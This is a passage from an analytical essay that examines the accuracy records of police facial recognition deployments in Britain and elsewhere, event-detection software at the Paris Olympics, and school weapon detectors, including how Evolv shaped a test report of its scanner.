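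Such a difference disadvantages different groups depending on why people are on the watchlist. When police are looking for suspects, it means that Black suspects are caught more often than white suspects who walk down the same street. Watchlists also include missing people at risk of harm, and among them, those the system recognises less often are worse off.

After the tests, Essex Police checked the outcomes of its earlier deployments and reported no disparity following an alert, a stop or an arrest. This check can't show whether the system misses some groups more often, because a lower TPIR means that more people on the watchlist pass without triggering an alert. In notes published by Essex's Data Ethics Committee (2025), the force accepted that it can't determine whom the software missed. If it recorded the make-up of the watchlist, it could compare that with the make-up of the people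 who triggered alerts. The comparison would be rough, since some groups on the list may go to the town centre more often than others.

### The case for staying at 55

The tests led to conflicting conclusions about the threshold. The Cambridge researchers suggested setting it below 55, which would find more wanted people and, in their view, could still avoid false alerts. The laboratory's figures supported keeping the force's existing threshold.

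Essex Police asked Paul Taylor, the national Police Chief Scientific Adviser, to interpret the results. He advised against going below 50 unless the force had an exceptional need to find more people, and against going above 55 because of the danger of missing offenders. He said the force could go down to 51, but that a 1.7% gain in identifications was "not necessarily worth" 0.23% more false alarms.

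These two percentages come from the laboratory's results with 180,000 photographs. For a list of 2,000, the increase in the FPIR would be about 90 times smaller. The choice looks different for an imaginary day in Essex on which 20,000 people pass the camera, 15 of them on the watchlist:

| Effect of lowering the threshold from 55 to 51 | Average change per day |
|---|---|
| Extra false alerts with 180,000 photographs | 46 |
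| Extra false alerts with 2,000 photographs | 0.5 |
| Extra correct alerts under the laboratory's conditions | 0.3 |
| Extra correct alerts under Chelmsford's conditions | about 0.6 |

The last row is an estimate. With a TPIR near 50%, more correct matches score just below the threshold, so lowering it by the same amount would find roughly 4% more of the people on the list instead of 1.7%. (This again assumes bell-shaped scores.)

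With the force's usual watchlist, moving from 55 to 51 would therefore add about one false alert every two days and perhaps one correct alert every two to four days. Keeping 55 is reasonable for a force that gives more weight to protecting innocent people. Moving to 51 would also be reasonable, especially if officers reject most false alerts before they stop anyone. The two options are much more evenly matched than they appear from Taylor's percentages.

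The same confusion appears on the force's website, which puts the likelihood of a false alert at less than 0.2%, "equating to" fewer than 1 in 57,000 faces. But 0.2% is 1 in 500. The percentage comes from the list of 180,000 photographs, and the 1 in 57,000 figure comes from the projection for a list of 1,800.

Essex Police had also relied on figures for the wrong product. According to Biometric Update, an earlier impact assessment said the force would set the threshold at 0.6 or above to treat groups equally. That value came from the laboratory's test of NEC's software, which has its own scoring scale, so it did not show which threshold was right for Corsight's software.

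### Pausing and starting again

Essex Police stopped using LFR on 26 August 2025, after three false alerts in nine days. Jennings describes each one:

- On 18 August, the system accepted a very low-quality watchlist photograph, a file of only 1.9 kilobytes, that it should have rejected.
- On 23 August, the photograph was of reasonable quality. The score was 55.19, just above the threshold, and the two people looked very similar.
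- On 26 August, the system matched a passer-by with a side view of a missing child. The file was large, and the score was 75.46.

The last score is especially worrying because no false alert in the laboratory's test scored above 61, even with 180,000 photographs on the list. Those were all custody photographs, so the test didn't cover side views, old thumbnails or other pictures a force may have to use when looking for a missing person. A threshold of 61 would have prevented the false alert of 23 August but not the one three days later.

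On its website, the force attributes all its false alerts, including an earlier one caused by a thumbnail, to poor-quality photographs. Jennings's description of 23 August doesn't fit this explanation. The force has since required faces in watchlist photographs to be at least 100 pixels wide. This should keep out thumbnails, but it won't prevent false alerts caused by large side-view photographs or lookalikes.

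Accounts differ on the reason for the pause. Jennings links it to the false alerts, but also lists it among the force's responses to the Cambridge report. The summary of the tests mentions only the Cambridge report. According to Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*, the force stopped for an audit by the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator. But the audit took place in November, more than two months after the force stopped using the vans, so it probably wasn't the original reason. The public learned of the pause only in March 2026, when the regulator published its findings.

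During the pause, the force consulted Essex's independent Data Ethics Committee (2025). At a meeting in late 2025, the committee advised it not to ignore either test, and to bring the laboratory and the Cambridge researchers together to work out why their results differed. The committee also recommended regular testing suited to the people of Essex. The force says it adopted the recommendations and favoured neither report, but in its summary it doesn't explain the gap or mention the 89% or the 50.7%. It says only that both studies showed the software performing "at a high level", which is hard to reconcile with missing half the people on the watchlist.

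Big Brother Watch, a British privacy campaign group, accused the force of taking the company's claims at face value and using "a system they had not even tested". The accusation was slightly exaggerated, because the force had the American results from 2022 and ran a two-day acceptance test in July 2024, before the first deployment, with police officers of different ages and ethnicities. But that test was small and internal, and the Cambridge experiment came six months after regular use began. The campaigners were right that the force had no independent evidence of how well the software worked from its vans in the street.

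According to Computer Weekly, the force had answered earlier criticism by pointing out that it had commissioned both studies. It deserves credit for this and for publishing the unflattering 50.7% result. It told Wilding and Booth that it had paused because of the potential bias, worked with the supplier to update the software, and then sought further academic assessment. It was now confident that it could resume, and promised to keep checking the results for bias.

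Stevens (2026) reports in *Police force stops using facial recognition tech* that the force believes the update corrected the problem. Jennings is more cautious, writing that the supplier has reduced the disparity and is working on further improvements. To show that the gap between Black and white people has shrunk, the force would have to send a similar group of actors past the vans again. The laboratory result can't serve as that check because it came from different people and conditions.

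Deployments resumed in April 2026 at a threshold of 55, and the company has since reported no false matches in 353,000 scanned faces. The system in the vans now requires a larger image of each face, rejects small watchlist photographs and may run newer software. These changes could have raised or lowered the TPIR. Repeating the Chelmsford walks with 188 actors would fairly reliably detect a change of 10 percentage points or more.

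## What records of ordinary operation show

Between June 2018 and February 2019, Fussey and Murray of the University of Essex watched officers run the last six of the Metropolitan Police's ten live facial recognition (LFR) trials. Their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service’s Trial* (2019) traces what happened after 42 alerts that officers could act on. Officers in the control room rejected 16 because the two pictures didn't seem to show the same person. They tried to stop the other 26 people but lost 4, usually in the crowd. Identity checks on the remaining 22 confirmed 8 alerts and disproved 14.

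The alerts were therefore verifiably correct in 8 of 42 cases, or 19%. *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* (Thompson, 2019), an article in the trade magazine Police Professional, made the stronger claim that four out of five people identified as possible suspects were innocent. But nobody checked the person's identity in 20 of the 42 cases. Precision was 19% if all 20 of those alerts were false and 67% if all were correct, though neither extreme is likely. If the control room was right about all 16 rejections, and the alerts for the 4 people lost in the crowd were correct at the same rate as those for the 22 people officers stopped, precision was a little over 22%.

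### Four error rates from the same trials

The Metropolitan Police objected to the report's "negative and unbalanced tone". The force preferred to divide the errors by the number of faces the system had processed, which gave an error rate of 0.1%. Fussey and Murray describe other ways of counting too, and together they give four very different figures:

| What counts as an error | Divided by | Error rate |
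|---|---|---|
| Alerts not confirmed as correct (34) | All alerts (42) | 81% |
| Alerts disproved by an identity check (14) | People stopped (22) | 64% |
| Alerts rejected by the control room (16) | All alerts (42) | 38% |
| False alerts | All faces processed | 0.1% |

The third method comes from an evaluation of the South Wales trials. It counts an alert as correct if the operator thinks it is, so it would count the alerts for the 14 people whom the London officers wrongly stopped as correct.

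The first and last figures, 0.1% and 64%, differ so much because they divide almost the same number of errors by different totals. Thompson doesn't report how many faces the force counted. At an error rate of 0.1%, the 14 disproved alerts would imply a crowd of about 14,000, and all 34 unconfirmed ones would imply about 34,000. Either way, the system didn't flag at least 99.7% of people, yet most of its alerts were probably wrong because very few of the people walking past were on the watchlist. The 0.1% is the risk of a false alert for a shopper walking past the camera, and the 64% is the chance that an officer who stopped somebody had the wrong person.

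The force's later record is far better. According to POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office, 2,067 of the force's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were true, a precision of 99.5%. According to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, the ten false alerts came from more than three million faces, or about 1 in 300,000. Correct alerts per face were at most about three times as frequent as in the observed trials, while false alerts fell to about 1/300 of the old rate of 0.1%. Most of the gain in precision therefore came from fewer false alerts rather than more wanted people in the crowd.

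Eight of the ten false alerts involved Black people. The force wrote in its report on the deployments that this was a very small sample and that the imbalance wasn't statistically significant. But even with only ten alerts, if they fell on passers-by at random and Black people made up less than about half of those passing, the chance of eight or more involving Black people would be below 5%. The force may have used a different calculation, or several alerts may have come from one person or one photograph. Without those details, its conclusion is hard to accept.

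### What a log contains and what it lacks

*Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025 (accessible)* (2026) is an unusually clear log of the Home Office's trial at the ferry port of Holyhead in Wales. For each deployment, it lists the time, the number of cameras, the size of the watchlist and the threshold, along with the number of faces seen, correct and incorrect alerts, stops that followed each kind of alert, and arrests. In one deployment, which lasted four minutes in the middle of the night, the system counted 144 faces.

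Over eight deployments, the system scanned 7,512 faces and raised two alerts, both correct. One led to an arrest or another formal outcome. By the rule of three, no false alerts in 7,512 faces gives an upper limit of about 1 in 2,500 on the false positive identification rate (FPIR). The trial's target was 1 in 1,000, according to Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK POC of live facial recognition*, so even this small log shows that the system met the target on those days.

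As in any live deployment, the log does not record wanted people who walked past unrecognised. It would show the same two correct alerts whether two people on the watchlist had walked past or twenty, but the true positive identification rate (TPIR) would be 100% in the first case and 10% in the second.

Essex Police's record since it resumed deployments in April 2026 shows how large the gap can be. The system raised 173 alerts, all of them correct according to its supplier. The force had two independent measurements of the TPIR from before the restart:

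| If the TPIR is | Passages by people on the watchlist | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| 89.3%, as in the National Physical Laboratory's test | about 194 | about 21 |
| 50.7%, as in the Cambridge test | about 341 | about 168 |

The log can't be used to tell which row applies. A police force with a log full of correct alerts may be missing a tenth of the people it is looking for, or half of them.

### Five recent records

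Police and border authorities have released figures for several other deployments since late 2025. In this table, the counts for Holyhead and Croydon come from the authorities, and the others come from the supplier or the trade press.

| Deployment | Faces | Alerts | False alerts | Arrests | Arrests per 10,000 faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holyhead port, November 2025 | 7,512 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.3 |
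| Croydon, October 2025 to March 2026 | over 470,000 | at least 174 | 1 | 173 | 3.7 |
| British Transport Police, from February 2026 | over 500,000 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Western Australia, 2026 | over 900,000 | 209 | at most 130 | 79 | 0.9 |
| Essex, from April 2026 | 353,000 | 173 | 0 | 57 | 1.6 |

Two of the entries are bounds, which assume that every arrest followed a separate correct alert. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* doesn't give the number of alerts in Croydon, where the force fixed cameras to lampposts and other street furniture instead of using vans. The Western Australian figures come from Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*. If 79 of the 209 alerts in Western Australia led to arrests, at most 130 were false, so the FPIR was at most 1 in 6,900.

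All the deployments except Essex used software from NEC, though not necessarily the same version, but their arrests per 10,000 faces range from 0 to 3.7. The arrest rate evidently depends at least as much on whom the police put on the watchlist, where they set up and how busy the place is as on the quality of the software.

Croydon's one false alert in 470,000 faces is an excellent result, but a rate based on a single event is imprecise. The 95% interval runs from about 1 in 84,000 to less than 1 in 10 million. Even 1 in 84,000 is far below the College of Policing's suggested limit of 1 in 1,000.

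In Essex, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the false alert rate of 3 ÷ 353,000, or about 1 in 118,000. This is lower than the laboratory's projection of 1 in 51,000 for a watchlist of 2,000 photographs, which would have produced about seven false alerts. The chance of seeing none at that rate is about 0.1%. The force now requires larger faces and better watchlist photographs, which may have removed most of the false alerts. The projection was also uncertain because it depended on three people.

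The limit holds only if somebody checked every alert. According to Biometric Update, which relied on the supplier's announcement, officers intervened after 143 of the 173 alerts. Nobody stopped the other 30 people, so it isn't clear how the force could know that those alerts were correct. An operator may have confidently recognised the person, or no officer may have been free to make the stop. If all 30 were false, the FPIR would be about 1 in 12,000, which is still low but ten times the limit from the rule of three.

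The Home Office repeated its Holyhead trial over three days in February 2026, with a watchlist of 6,535 people, up from 1,942 in the first deployment. The Irish Times' *Facial recognition trial on Dublin-Holyhead route scans thousands but finds no matches* (2026) reports that the system found no matches, but officers arrested two people during the operation. The Home Office didn't explain how, if at all, the arrests were connected with the cameras, so "two arrests during an LFR deployment" would be misleading on its own.

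### Half a million faces and no correct alert

British Transport Police, who police Britain's railways, began a trial of facial recognition at large London stations on 11 February 2026. By June the system had scanned more than 330,000 faces and raised one alert, which was false, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). After six months and 18 deployments, it had scanned more than 500,000 faces and raised no other alerts.

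At Croydon's rate, that many faces would have led to about 184 arrests, so the difference isn't bad luck. The reason may be that hardly anyone on the watchlist walked past the cameras, or that the system missed people on the list who did.

Suppose people on the watchlist made W passages and the system recognised each with probability t, the TPIR. If the passages are independent, the chance of no correct alert is (1 − t)^W. The table shows the largest W for which that chance is still at least 5%:

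| TPIR | Most watchlist passages compatible with no correct alert |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 10% | 28 |
| 1% | about 300 |

The trial's record could therefore have come from a good system and a single wanted passenger, or from a nearly useless system and 300 wanted passengers. The one false alert shows that the software was comparing faces with photographs at the time, but not how well it did so.

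Other evidence makes the bottom of the table unlikely. The Metropolitan Police also use NEC's software, and found many wanted people in Croydon. For the TPIR at the stations to be 1%, something would have to be badly wrong with the cameras, the light or the photographs. The force told reporters that it had started with a narrower watchlist, according to CNews' *Испытание ПО для распознавания лиц полицией провалилось* (2026), a Russian summary of a *Guardian* report. Fraser Sampson, a former biometrics commissioner who now works for a company that installs face recognition in shops, said that several things have to be right, including location, time of day and the make-up of the watchlist.

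However, the same article reports that during the trial officers found people wanted by the courts and by other police forces, but not through the cameras. If any of them were on that day's watchlist and had walked through the recognition zone, the system missed them. Otherwise, their arrests aren't evidence of how well the software works. The article doesn't specify whether they were on the list or entered the zone, but the force could probably have worked this out. British Transport Police say on their website that they keep video from the LFR cameras for 31 days, so an officer could check in that time whether each arrested person appears in the footage and on the list.

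The force could also replay the video at a lower threshold, as Essex Police did with footage from Southend, to see whether anyone scored just below the original one. More simply, it could put some staff on the list and have them walk past, as the Metropolitan Police did in their early trials. Twenty such walks per deployment would have made 360 over the trial, far more than needed to distinguish a TPIR of 90% from one of 50%.

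The trial cost about £321,000. In August the force announced that the trial would continue for another four months, and British Transport Police's *BTP expands Live Facial Recognition (LFR) trial into London Underground stations* describes the move into the Underground. More stations and a longer watchlist may well produce some correct alerts, which would show that the system can recognise people, but the number of misses would still be unknown.

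### How officers' checks change the outcome

British police forces emphasise that a person makes the final decision. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* calls it crucial that trained officers review every alert before anyone acts. In the observed trials, if all 16 rejected alerts were in fact false, the control room caught 16 of 30 false alerts, leaving aside the 4 people who got away, and so roughly halved the number of innocent people whom officers stopped, to 14. Fussey and Murray call the officers' judgement of these matches "extremely unreliable" and describe a presumption in favour of intervening. They also noticed that officers were slightly more willing to reject alerts in the later trials.

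Better software may make it harder for officers to review alerts well. In the early trials, an officer who trusted every alert would soon have found out that many were wrong. At the precision reported for 2024–25, an officer sees one false alert for every 207 correct ones, and so gets little practice at noticing them. The only false alert in Croydon led to a brief stop that the review didn't prevent, though this is just one case.

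Officers' decisions also reduce the number of wanted people the police reach. In the London trials, officers found 22 of the 26 people they went after, or 85%. If the software has a TPIR of 89%, the operator accepts 95% of correct alerts (an invented figure), and officers find 85% of those people, the police stop about 72% of the wanted people who pass (0.89 × 0.95 × 0.85). A force could therefore gain more from putting two more officers further down the street than from buying better software.

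The records do not show some errors, including alerts that operators wrongly reject, people whom officers lose in the crowd, and correct face matches that lead to a mistaken stop. Fussey and Murray found that some people were on the watchlist for serious offences that the courts had already dealt with. The software recognised them correctly, so the alerts would count as successes. Officers then arrested some of them for lesser offences that would probably not have put them on the list.

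The outcome police forces mention most often is that no false alert has ever led to an arrest, but this leaves out stops. In 2024, police near London Bridge stopped Shaun Thompson, a community worker against knife crime, because of a false alert. They held him for about 30 minutes, according to City AM's *Facial recognition trial at London Bridge flags children in early tests*. He wasn't arrested, so his case doesn't contradict the claim. Thompson and the campaign group Big Brother Watch took the force to court and lost. Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* reports that in April 2026 the High Court ruled that the force's use of LFR didn't breach human rights and privacy law. The ruling concerned the law and isn't evidence about the error rates either way.

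A log could easily record these cases, with one column for alerts that nobody resolved and another for the length of each mistaken stop. The operator would also have to enter a decision before hearing the result of the identity check. After a few hundred alerts, a force would know how often its operators were right, which none of the five recent records shows.

### Software that looked for events at the Paris Olympics

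France collected a similar record for software that looks for events instead of faces. A May 2023 law let police and transport operators connect such software, until March 2025, to cameras at large public gatherings, including the 2024 Olympics. It banned facial recognition. The software could look for eight things: people or vehicles in a forbidden area, movement against the permitted direction, excessive crowd density, sudden crowd movements, abandoned objects, people who had fallen, fires and weapons.

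A committee under Christian Vigouroux, a senior French administrative judge, evaluated the experiment and reported in January 2025. The results varied greatly with the type of event, the place and the position of the cameras:

| Event | Result |
|---|---|
| Entry into a forbidden area, movement in the wrong direction | The most reliable |
| Crowd density | Mixed, with difficulty counting large numbers of people |
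| Abandoned objects | Poor, with many false alerts |
| Crowd movements, falls, fires, weapons | Poor, or too little evidence to judge |

Checking whether a person is behind a line is easier than recognising an abandoned bag, because it takes only one or two frames. For a bag, the software has to link it with an owner and determine whether that owner has left. On the cameras of the railway company SNCF, the software raised 270 alerts for abandoned objects, of which 62% were false and only 21 were useful to staff. Of the remaining 80 or so, some presumably concerned real bags that met the software's definition but needed no action, for example because the owner was standing nearby. The share of alerts that were useful, 8%, is therefore a better measure of whether the software saves work than the 38% that were technically correct.

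As with LFR, these figures are shares of the alerts. Detection of rare events is the hardest to judge from such a record, because the software can run all summer, with many chances to raise false alerts, without a fire in front of the cameras to detect.

Despite the mixed results, Parliament voted to extend the experiment to March 2027 as part of a law on transport security. The Constitutional Council struck down the extension in April 2025 on the procedural ground that it had too little to do with the original bill. The government then included a new extension, to the end of 2027, in its bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics.

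### Arrests, crime figures and benefit

Accuracy alone doesn't determine whether a system is worth having, since an accurate one can make little difference to crime and one that misses half the people on its list can still be useful. The Croydon pilot is the best recent case for a benefit, because the police found many people and wrongly flagged only one. They reported that crime in the area fell by 10.5% compared with the same six months a year earlier, and violence against women and girls by 21%.

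Those falls are weak evidence that the cameras reduced crime. The police published no figures for a similar area without cameras, so crime may have fallen just as much elsewhere. They chose Croydon because it was a crime hotspot. If the year before was unusually bad even for Croydon, some fall was likely whatever the police did. They also chose it partly because earlier LFR deployments there had succeeded, so LFR may already have been in use during the comparison year.

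The cameras were also on for only about 101 hours, a little over 2% of the six months, based on 173 arrests at a rate of one every 35 minutes. They could have affected crime as a whole only if offenders were in custody or frightened away during the other 98% of the time. That is possible if a few of the people arrested had been committing many offences, and the police note that 61% of the offences linked to the arrests took place in Croydon. But officers also came to the high street for every deployment, and their presence alone may have deterred people.

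The press release gives percentages but not the number of crimes. A 21% fall from 100 offences to 79 would be within ordinary year-to-year variation, but a fall from 1,000 to 790 would not.

Arrests don't measure benefit directly either, because the police might have caught some of the same people anyway. One woman arrested in Croydon had been unlawfully at large for more than 20 years, which is good evidence that LFR can find someone whom other methods didn't. The benefit is less clear for a man wanted over a rape reported during the pilot, because detectives were presumably already looking for him.

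Arrest counts should also include only the arrests that alerts caused. British Transport Police left the people they arrested for assault, theft and carrying knives during the trial out of their LFR results, because the cameras hadn't led officers to them. A Metropolitan Police lawyer made the same distinction in court when she counted 801 arrests in a year "specifically as a result of LFR". Essex Police's supplier makes a stronger claim, that officers couldn't have made the same 143 interventions with their former approach. That may be right, but many of the interventions ended without an arrest.

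Critics also cite arrest figures. Biometric Update's *London police mark 1000 arrests through live facial recognition* reports Big Brother Watch's calculation that LFR accounted for only 0.15% of arrests in London. That is a small part of the city's policing, but LFR could still be efficient, since only a few officers use it for a few hours at a time. Arrests per officer-hour, adjusted for the seriousness of the offence, would be a fairer comparison, but none of the five records includes the hours that officers spent on the street.

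After three months, police in Western Australia claimed a "tangible increase in community safety" (McConvey, 2026, *Western Australia Police claim LFR trial success after 900K scans*). Three months and 79 arrests are unlikely to be enough to show this. Britain could soon run a better test, because the government has promised to pay for 40 more LFR vans. If more towns want a van than can have one in the first year, the government could choose by lottery and compare crime in the towns that got vans with crime in those still waiting.

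## Weapon detectors in tests and in real incidents

The French evaluators found the results for weapon detection either poor or too scarce to judge. American schools have used weapon detectors on a much larger scale, and some of the failures have led to official investigations. The Intercept's *AI Tries (and Fails) to Detect Weapons in Schools* counted more than 65 school districts that had bought or tested such systems between 2018 and 2023, for a total of over $45 million.

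Camera software for detecting weapons can find only a gun that somebody is holding in the open. A walk-through scanner detects metal with an electromagnetic field, so it can find a hidden weapon, but only at the entrance where it stands. According to the Maryland Center for School Safety's *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools* (2025), four of the state's 24 school districts used camera software and three used walk-through scanners with AI every day. The centre notes that none of these systems is 100% accurate and that a person has to check every alert.

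The scanner with the most public test record, Evolv Express, belongs to the second kind. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) explains that it uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to work out the size, shape and composition of hidden objects. It is therefore not mainly a computer vision system, but it is included here because drafts, emails and unpublished results from one of its tests became public and show how a supplier can shape a test report.

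### Testing cameras with a visible gun

Omnilert, an American supplier of camera software, told CNN that its product detects a visible gun in less than a second and then sends a picture and a short video for a person to check. Its competitor ZeroEyes, whose own staff check the pictures, claims to confirm a gun and alert the school and the police within three to five seconds. Neither figure measures the share of visible guns that the software misses.

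Measuring that share requires someone to carry a gun past the cameras while a tester keeps a record, much as actors stage break-ins. A good result in one corridor may not apply to the next. The Maryland centre notes that detection depends heavily on how a system is configured, that districts usually connect only some of a school's cameras, and that low-resolution cameras may need replacing. A district with thousands of cameras could stage one run with an imitation gun at each of 300 randomly chosen cameras, outside school hours. If the software detected the gun in 80% of the runs, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points. The district could count false alarms separately, on ordinary school days.

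The test should include the people who check the alerts, but this is hard to arrange. Reviewers who know about the test will expect a gun and may respond faster than usual, but if they aren't told, they may send armed police. The tester could tell the police dispatcher but not the reviewers, so that the tester can time the reviewers' call and the dispatcher knows not to send officers.

Independent results would be more useful to a school than the suppliers' own figures. The Intercept found little peer-reviewed research showing that AI gun detection prevents shootings. The Maryland centre plans to collect formal evaluations of the technology for its final report, due in December 2026.

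### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

On the evening of 20 October 2025, a 16-year-old was sitting with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. He told The Baltimore Banner that he had finished a packet of crisps and put the packet in his pocket. Omnilert's software, which was connected to the school's cameras, flagged a possible gun. Police later arrived, pointed their guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him, finding only the crisp packet.

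Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the times:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | The software raises the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 pm | Two school safety managers and a police department official review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local station |
| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

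The reviewers corrected the software's mistake within about two minutes, but armed police still arrived 17 minutes later. Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated why. The principal had received the alert as a text message, which the district sends to school staff only for their information. According to The Baltimore Banner, the principal opened the video, enlarged the picture and tried to contact the safety staff, but noticed the cancellation only after the police said they had cleared the school grounds. The inspector general's office found that zooming in on a phone could cause someone to miss the cancellation message.

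The company and the district both said that the technology had worked as intended. The reviewers did make the right decision quickly, but the district had also sent the unchecked alert to 15 people, 10 of them in the police department, and any of the 15 could act on it. Once the police become involved, the district loses control over the alert, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*. The inspector general's office recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and train staff and police twice a year. The office couldn't confirm that the original in-person training had taken place, because the district had no attendance records.

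Accounts differ on what set off the software. A company spokesperson said that the lighting on the crisp packet and other problems with the image made the packet look like a gun. The inspector general's office concluded that the software had reacted to the position and angle of the pupil's hand, which held an unidentified item.

The pupil is Black, and his grandfather believes that race played a part. The inspector general's office found no bias, reasoning that the software detects objects and doesn't use race or gender. This is weak evidence, because software can make more errors for one group even if race isn't an input. A single alert can't settle the question, but the district has thousands from the past few years and could check whether the false ones involve Black pupils more often than would be expected from how often they appear on camera.

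Fewer than 1% of those alerts required a call to the police. If the 9,500 cameras had raised 5,000 alerts in two years, each camera would have averaged about one alert every four years, but staff would have had to cancel more than 4,950 alerts in total. If somebody missed the cancellation and called the police in 1 of every 1,000 of those cases, police would have responded about five times to a gun that didn't exist.

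### No alert in Nashville

In January 2025, Omnilert's software raised no alert when a pupil opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee. He killed another pupil and then himself. The human reviewers who check the software's alerts therefore had nothing to review.

The school district said the shooter was too far from the cameras, according to WPLN News' *He survived the Antioch High shooting*. Omnilert's chief executive said the gun wasn't visible, according to Gizmodo's *School's AI Gun Detector Failed to Detect Gun in Nashville School Shooting*. In a later statement to WPLN News, the company said the district had connected the software to about a quarter of the school's cameras. Only one of these was in the cafeteria, and it was pointing at a different part of the room.

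If the gun was in the picture but too far away, it may have covered too few pixels to be detected. The surveillance camera in the clothing tests by Huang and colleagues recorded about 50 pixels per metre at a distance of 20 metres, so a 20 cm pistol would be about 10 pixels long. A closer or sharper camera, or perhaps better software, might have detected the gun. If the camera was pointing elsewhere, no software could have detected it. The cafeteria video would show which explanation is right.

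Omnilert argues that the software was working, since it later detected police officers' guns on several cameras, including the one in the cafeteria. This is good evidence that the cafeteria camera was connected and that the software could recognise a gun in front of it. The company doesn't say how many of the officers' visible guns the software missed, so the detection rate can't be calculated.

The district connected only a quarter of its cameras to the software, which would have limited even a perfect detector. If a drawn gun is equally likely to appear in front of any camera, and the software detects 80% of guns in front of connected cameras, it will detect only 20% overall.

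The district's director, Adrienne Battle, said an alert probably wouldn't have made a difference. According to Tennessee Firefly's *Antioch High School students taking part in metal detection pilot program*, police officers based at the school reached the cafeteria less than two minutes after the shooter drew his gun. The reviewers in Baltimore County took one to two minutes to decide, which supports her view. A team as fast as ZeroEyes claims to be might have saved some time. But Omnilert believes the gun was hidden until the shooting began, and if so, camera software could hardly have given an earlier warning.

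A pupil wounded by the shooter has sued Omnilert, and his lawyer calls the missing alert a failure of AI. Since the shooting, the district has connected the software to more cameras and installed Evolv's scanners in all its middle and high schools.

### Evolv's walk-through test

Evolv's chief executive, Peter George, had claimed that the company had signatures for "all the guns, all the bombs and all the large tactical knives". In October 2021 the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4), part of the University of Southern Mississippi, tested Evolv's scanner in Columbus, Ohio. Evaluators rated each function out of 3.

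The public report of March 2022 gave an overall score of 2.84. A longer, private version contained the detailed results. IPVM, a research company that studies security equipment, obtained it through a public records request and shared it with the BBC.

According to BBC News' *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned*, the scanner failed to detect large knives in 42% of 24 walk-throughs, or 10 misses. If the walk-throughs were independent, the 95% Wilson interval for the true miss rate is roughly 24% to 61%.

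However, the scanner missed certain knives every time, so its overall miss rate depends on which knives the evaluators brought. With a different selection, it might have missed 20% or 70%.

IPVM gives the overall detection rate for knives as 53%, and the BBC's figure implies 58%, both far from George's claim. No whole number of detections out of 24 comes to 53%, so IPVM may have used a different set of trials or averaged the rates for different knives.

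The scanner did much better with guns, and detected many types every time. It missed one type of handgun on two walk-throughs, according to WCNC Charlotte, and IPVM puts the detection rate for that handgun at 92%. These figures imply about 25 walk-throughs with it, few enough that the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 25%. An evaluator said the scanner detected this gun every time until the testers made the task harder, so the detection rate in the harder part of the test must have been below 92%.

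### What the public report left out

The two versions gave buyers very different information:

| | Public report | Private report |
|---|---|---|
| Metal weapons | One average score of 2.7 for eight assessments | A separate score for each assessment |
| Large knives | No separate result | 1.3 out of 3 |
| The handgun it sometimes missed | No separate result | 92% detected |
| Evaluators' comments on knives | None | Detection "not consistent" and "unreliable" |

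The average for the eight assessments barely reflected the result for knives. A score of zero for knives would have lowered the average only from 2.7 to about 2.5. The overall score of 2.84 reflected the knife result even less, because it gave knife detection no more weight than an icon that shows when a tablet has lost its connection.

IPVM's *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results* draws on more than 1,000 pages of documents to describe how Evolv shaped NCS4's test of its scanner. A draft agreement names Evolv as the test's sponsor, and two people familiar with the cost estimated it at about $20,000. Evolv also wrote much of the list of test criteria and delivered the final version the day before the test. The criterion for knives set no minimum detection rate, so the scanner could miss any number of them without clearly failing.

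The report then went through at least 14 drafts. An Evolv employee used tracked changes to delete the conclusion that "knives were not consistently detected" and the score of 1.3. A warning that umbrellas and other harmless items "will produce false alerts" was changed to say that they "may". NCS4 didn't accept every request. When Evolv's marketing chief asked it to delete a low score for the audible alarm, it kept the score.

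NCS4 replied that Evolv hadn't edited the report directly and that the tracked changes were only a way to collect feedback. It said it hadn't changed any ratings, and that the evaluators had approved any changes to their comments. It also said its reports are "not research output or a validation of capabilities". Evolv had advertised this report as "third party validation" by a "fully independent third party".

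Evolv didn't dispute the private report's conclusions. It said it had asked for no changes to the scores, although its request about the audible alarm contradicts this. It also said customers could read the private report under a confidentiality agreement, and that publishing the details would give people a "blueprint" for getting around security.

The security argument is a good reason not to publish which knives the scanner missed, but it hardly justifies withholding the overall rate. Schools can use that rate to judge how far to rely on the scanner, and it gives an attacker little help. NIST handled the same problem better by publishing error rates even for the types of attack it kept secret.

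Buyers may not know the private version exists, so they can't count on asking for it either. Columbus City Schools, in the city where the test took place, told reporters it hadn't received a copy before buying the scanners.

A test can still be useful when the supplier pays for it, since somebody has to. Supplier funding becomes a serious problem when the supplier also chooses the criteria and can remove bad results, because readers then can't tell whether a good report reflects a strong product or the supplier's influence. A buyer should therefore ask for the contract, the original criteria and the evaluators' first draft as well as the final score.

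### Sensitivity and the stabbing in Utica

NCS4 tested the scanner at one of its highest sensitivity settings, according to IPVM. The setting works much like a face-match threshold, so a school that uses a less sensitive one should expect to miss more weapons than the scanner missed in the test. NCS4 didn't test laptops or other large harmless items, so its report doesn't show how many false alarms a school would get at the same detection rate. An advertisement could accurately quote the detection rate at a high setting and the false alarm rate at a low one, even though no customer could achieve both at once.

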